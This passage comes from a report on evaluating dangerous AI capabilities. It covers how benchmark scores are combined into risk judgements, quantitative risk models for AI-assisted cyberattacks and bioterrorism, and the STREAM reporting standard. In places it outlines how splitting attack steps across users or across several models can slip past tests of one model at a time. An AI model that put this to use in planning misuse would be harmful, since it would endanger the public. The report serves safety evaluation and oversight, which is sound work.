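Righetti, who helped to run the laboratory trial, proposes in his METR article that researchers run such trials about every six months and use them to check the benchmarks that developers run on each new model. He puts the cost of the first trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for developing the VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. He considers a shortage of skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money. Most of the cost is fixed, so adding another model to a trial is fairly cheap. If each group in a future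 trial used a different model, researchers could start to compare benchmark scores with practical help, although they would need many more than two or three models to tell whether a broad test predicts that help better than a narrow one.

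## How task scores are combined into a judgement of danger, and what is reported

Even a test that covers its whole domain produces many separate scores that someone has to combine into one decision about a model. Licensing bodies face the same problem when they test people, and they solve it in two ways.

In compensatory scoring, strength in one area offsets weakness in another. The NCLEX has a single passing standard, so a nurse who is weak on basic care can still pass by doing well on medication. In conjunctive scoring, the candidate has to pass every part. A crane operator who gets full marks on the written exam still has to pass the practical exam to get a licence. A licensing body can combine the two methods by letting good answers make up for bad ones within each part, but not between parts.

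Conjunctive scoring requires a pass on every part, so each extra part gives a capable candidate another chance to fail through bad luck. Someone with a 95% chance of passing each of ten parts has only about a 60% chance of passing them all, if the results are independent. In licensing, wrongly failing a candidate is unfair but rarely endangers the public. The risk is greater in a dangerous capability test, where passing is the sign of danger. If a developer adds safeguards only when a model passes every part, one unlucky failure can leave a dangerous model without them.

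### Why totals of 40 and 50 settle little

Ackerman and colleagues illustrate the problem with two imaginary models that each answer 100 questions about biological threats, divided into ten groups of ten. One model, which this report calls the generalist, answers four questions correctly in every group, for a total of 40. The other, the specialist, answers every question correctly in five groups and none in the other five, for a total of 50. The specialist seems more dangerous when only the totals are compared, but looking at the results by group can change that judgement.

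If a model has to get at least four questions right in every group, the generalist passes and the specialist fails. If the pass mark is five, both fail. Ackerman and colleagues don't say which model is more dangerous. Their groups stand for different measures of risk, such as accuracy, novelty and potential damage, and they use the example to show how much a total score leaves out.

The example becomes more revealing if the groups stand for ten steps that an attack can't do without. Suppose a model's share of correct answers in a group is its chance of getting a user through that step. The chance of completing the whole attack then depends on what the user can add:

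| What the user can add | With the generalist | With the specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.01% | 0% |
| The five steps the specialist can't do | 1% | 100% |
| The five steps the specialist can do | 1% | 0% |
| Nothing, but can try each step five times | 44% | 0% |

The specialist is extremely dangerous when used by someone with exactly the right skills, and useless to everyone else in the table. The danger from the generalist depends mainly on how well users can notice a failure and try again. The 44% is probably too high, because it was calculated as if the five tries were independent, and a model that lacks a piece of knowledge may make the same mistake every time.

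Other people or tools can also supply the missing steps. In cybercrime, attackers can buy some of them. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) mentions sellers of ready-made ransomware who have no expertise in cryptography. An attacker could also use a second AI model for the steps the first one fails, and testing each model alone would not reveal this. In biology, some of the missing parts are physical, so another chatbot could not supply them.

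Evaluators therefore need to know who the attacker is before they can combine scores sensibly. Irregular's *Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites*, written when the company was called Pattern Labs, likewise says that a model that succeeds at 5% of its tasks may or may not be dangerous, depending on the threat model. The guide adds that it is difficult to turn many results into one score, and that evaluators usually end up with several scores that aren't simply pass or fail. It also recommends some overlap between tests, so that a lucky or unlucky result on one doesn't decide the outcome.

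### Most safety benchmarks count passes and failures

Many benchmarks discard information before anyone tries to combine their results. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 166 (79%) use the proportion of passes or failures as their main or only measure. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harm, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels. Most of the other 22 rely on the benchmark authors' judgement or a language model's, or give no reason.

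The review covers all kinds of safety benchmarks, including tests for bias, toxic language and resistance to manipulation, so the 79% isn't an estimate for dangerous capability evaluations. But a capture-the-flag challenge has the same weakness if the grader only checks for the hidden string, because a model that completes nine steps out of ten gets a zero, just like a model that completes none.

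Yu and colleagues also object that a failure rate on a benchmark isn't the probability of harm in use. To get closer to it, they suggest taking account of how often people make each kind of request:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests.

Their example uses Claude 3 Haiku, an old model that refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content. In a collection of real conversations, 0.05% of requests were about self-harm and 5.93% were for sexual content. The formula gives about one unrefused request in 90,000 for self-harm and one in 110 for sexual content, a far larger difference than the refusal rates suggest. (The paper prints a figure equivalent to one in 800 for sexual content, which doesn't follow from its own formula.)

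This adjustment is useful for common harms. For attacks, it would be misleading on its own. Almost nobody asks for help with a biological weapon, so the result would be close to zero however much the model helped. Weighting a job's tasks by frequency has the same drawback. Yu and colleagues therefore want benchmarks to estimate severity as well as likelihood.

### Three ways to get from scores to risk

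Risk models are meant to estimate the harm itself. Three published proposals show how much this requires beyond a set of scores. Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose measuring how much a model lowers the cost of cyberattacks. Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, propose Bayesian networks, which link many uncertain quantities through probabilities. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), estimates how AI could change the risk of an epidemic started by one person or a group of up to five.

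| Method | What it takes in | What comes out | What experts have to guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost measure | A model's success rate and speed, the skill its user needs, and how easily the attack can be repeated | A proposed "cost differential score"; so far, only success rates and a heatmap of possible savings | The working days and expenses for each phase without AI |
| Bayesian network | Benchmark scores, red teaming, incident data and expert opinion | The probability that a risk is, for example, low, medium, high or intolerable | Much of the network's structure, and any probability without good data |
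| Bioterrorism model | The result of an uplift trial, a panel's verdict on attack plans, case studies and forecasts | The yearly chance of an epidemic, and expected deaths | Several of its six quantities, such as how many people would try |

The cost measure is compensatory, because savings in one phase make up for a lack of savings in another. In the survey by Rodriguez and colleagues, weaponization accounts for about 36% of an average attack's cost. A model that did all the weaponization for free and nothing else would save as much as a model that made every phase 36% cheaper. The two are equivalent only for an attacker who can pay experts to do the rest. Rodriguez and colleagues give no formula for combining success rate, speed and the other measures, so two teams could calculate different scores from the same results. Their experts gave cost ranges and rated their own confidence as low,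 medium or high, but the published averages include neither.

**A Bayesian network** is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with probabilities that specify how each variable affects the next. Suppose a model's test results lead experts to put a 70% chance on its being able to run a phishing campaign as well as a human expert. Jackson and colleagues cite an experiment in which an automated system got 54% of recipients to click, about the same as human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. The network would then predict a click rate of

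0.7 × 54% + 0.3 × 12% ≈ 41%.

If a new test raised the 70% to 90%, the prediction would rise to about 50%. A network can also include the rules that a step succeeds if either the model or the attacker can do it, and that the attack succeeds only if every step does. It could therefore distinguish the generalist from the specialist for each kind of user.

Jackson and colleagues developed their proposal partly in response to AI developers' thresholds, which mostly use words such as "meaningful" and "significant" and treat a model as either above or below the threshold. A few developers have used numbers. Magic, an AI company, set one of its thresholds at a tenfold fall in the cost of finding unknown software flaws or breaking critical infrastructure. An early version of OpenAI's framework mentioned a more than twofold time saving on important cyber tasks, but OpenAI later removed it.

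The Berkeley proposal is still far from a working risk model. Its main example, phishing, has a list of variables but no complete set of probabilities. Where data is scarce, the network would use experts' estimates and give more weight to the most confident experts, who may not be the most accurate. A risk model can have the same gaps as a test, so Jackson and colleagues also recommend checking the network's content validity by asking whether it leaves out an important variable, such as the deception of people.

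*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) goes further and builds such networks. It breaks attack scenarios down with MITRE ATT&CK, estimates the risk without AI, and then uses scores on the benchmarks Cybench and BountyBench to estimate how much AI increases the expected harm. Language models produced some of the values, which the paper compares with human estimates. If neither benchmark tests an ability, that ability can affect the result only through the estimators' guesses. Cybench scores are also now a poor basis for estimating the risk from new models, because the best ones already solve nearly all of its tasks.

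**The bioterrorism model** multiplies six quantities. Righetti starts with the number of people at each level of training. He then estimates the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share who would get past the authorities, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack would start an epidemic, and the number of people the epidemic would kill. Multiplication falls between the two kinds of scoring, because doubling one quantity makes up for halving another, but if any quantity is zero, the result is zero.

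In his main scenario, a trial shows that AI enables an extra 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to make a virus as complex as influenza, and an expert panel judges AI-assisted attack plans to be satisfactory. Without further safeguards, his estimates change as follows:

| | Without this AI help | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
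| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| Reviewers' median for the yearly chance | 0.1% | 0.6% |

The ranges in brackets cover 90% of his simulations and overlap a great deal. The six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters who reviewed his analysis gave similar estimates, but his figures may have influenced theirs.

Righetti values the 12,000 additional deaths at about $100 billion, which would count as "severe harm" under OpenAI's framework. He acknowledges that such assessments rely heavily on subjective judgement, and readers can try their own assumptions in a public calculator. The estimate covers only individuals and very small groups, so the total biological risk could be higher.

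Righetti's calculation doesn't use benchmark scores directly. A developer with only benchmark scores would first have to guess what an uplift trial would find. The closest real result is from the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which found no significant benefit from AI. But at the top of its 95% range, AI would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 17%, an increase of just over ten percentage points. So the largest trial so far can't quite rule out an increase that, together with good attack plans, would make Righetti's estimate of the risk about seven times as high.

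### What STREAM asks developers to disclose

Outsiders can check a judgement of danger only if they know which results went into it. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmark results. The team includes Righetti and staff of METR and SecureBio, and it consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups:

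- **Threat relevance:** which attacker and capability the test concerns, which scores would show that the capability is present or absent, and a sample question with an answer.
- **Construction and scoring:** the number and format of the questions, who wrote and checked the answer key, and how people or an automated grader marked the answers.
- **Elicitation:** which version of the model the developer tested, which safeguards were on, and what the developer did to get the best performance out of it.
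- **Model performance:** average or maximum scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions.
- **Baseline:** how people did on the test, with their qualifications, time and tools, or else why there is no human comparison and what replaces it.
- **Interpretation:** the conclusion about risk and how each test contributed to it, what evidence would have changed it, how performance may soon improve, how long staff had to consider the results, and whether they disagreed.

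Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders, so a single test usually has to meet between 19 and 23 of them. A reviewer gives each criterion one point, half a point or none. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report detailed enough for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion, so points on one criterion can't compensate for points lost on another.

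STREAM's scoring criteria address the kind of problem Ho and Berg found in Anthropic's 2025 trial, which had an unexplained threshold of 125%. But the first version of STREAM formally covers only benchmarks, and its advice on uplift trials is preliminary.

STREAM also asks developers to state any rule they use to combine results. In one invented example, a developer classes a model as an "elevated concern" if it meets at least three of five conditions:

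1. It scores above the average human expert on two or more benchmarks.
2. It raises novices' success by at least 30 percentage points.
3. Red teamers get past its safeguards at least 40% of the time.
4. Internal testing finds a major increase in threat for at least four scenarios.
5. More than half of an expert panel wants the strictest safeguards.

A model that raised novices' success by 80 points but met no other condition would avoid the label. Readers can at least notice this if the rule is stated. STREAM also requires developers to say whether they registered their interpretation in advance, which makes it harder to change a threshold after seeing the results.

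The standard covers the quality of reporting, not of the tests themselves, so a full and honest report on a poor test can satisfy it. It also requires little evidence of content validity. Developers have to explain why a test suits the threat and mention any major limitations, but they don't have to list the domain's parts or give the number of questions on each. A developer who hasn't noticed that a test leaves out a whole stage of an attack won't report the omission as a limitation.

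*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each report included some useful details that the others lacked. Safety concerns are unlikely to explain all the omissions, since a competitor judged at least some of the same kinds of detail safe to publish.

### Checking what developers can't publish

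Secrecy is better justified for hazardous task lists, such as the one Ackerman and colleagues share only with vetted users, but it makes coverage harder to check.

Publishing counts is a partial solution. Ackerman and colleagues give the number of tasks and queries in each of their nine categories without revealing most of the tasks. For example, acquisition has 24 tasks and 279 queries, while attack enhancement has 5 tasks and 30 queries. A developer could publish similar counts for its own test questions, along with the kind of four-field record that Hua and colleagues designed to show what a grader checks. Readers could then at least see if a category had no questions.

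STREAM allows developers to black out hazardous parts of a sample question. Its invented example hides the pathogen and the method but still shows the format, the approximate length of the hidden passages and the question's difficulty relative to the rest of the test. When even this would reveal too much, the developer can give the details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. The developer then loses no points for leaving the details out.

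Such a statement is useful for judging coverage only if the outside body had the task list, or enough expertise and time to write its own. With just the test questions, reviewers can judge whether each one is relevant but can't find out what is missing. Readers can't tell from a short statement that "experts reviewed the test" which kind of review took place.

Outside evaluators can also run the tests and report the results themselves. In its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio describes testing the model with OpenAI's filters for hazardous biology requests off and finding it highly capable on all of SecureBio's biology benchmarks. SecureBio publishes its own reports where it considers disclosure appropriate, so that a developer can't present the findings out of context, and corrects the reports if it finds errors.

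SecureBio gives developers only summary statistics, to stop them from training models for particular tasks. This protects the tests, but it can hide the pattern of a model's strengths and weaknesses. A developer who received only a total of 40 or 50 couldn't tell whether the model was a generalist or a specialist. Separate results for each benchmark would preserve some of the pattern without revealing any questions.

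*Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, recommends that reports describe the main methods, the models tested and, for studies with people, how much the participants know about biology. These details help readers interpret a result, but they don't show which parts of an attack the evaluation left out.

Outside review also needs a clear rule to check the developer's decision against. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had become fuller but sometimes still lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clarity about who decides. Without a threshold, even a reviewer with every score and the full task list couldn't tell whether a developer had followed its own policy.
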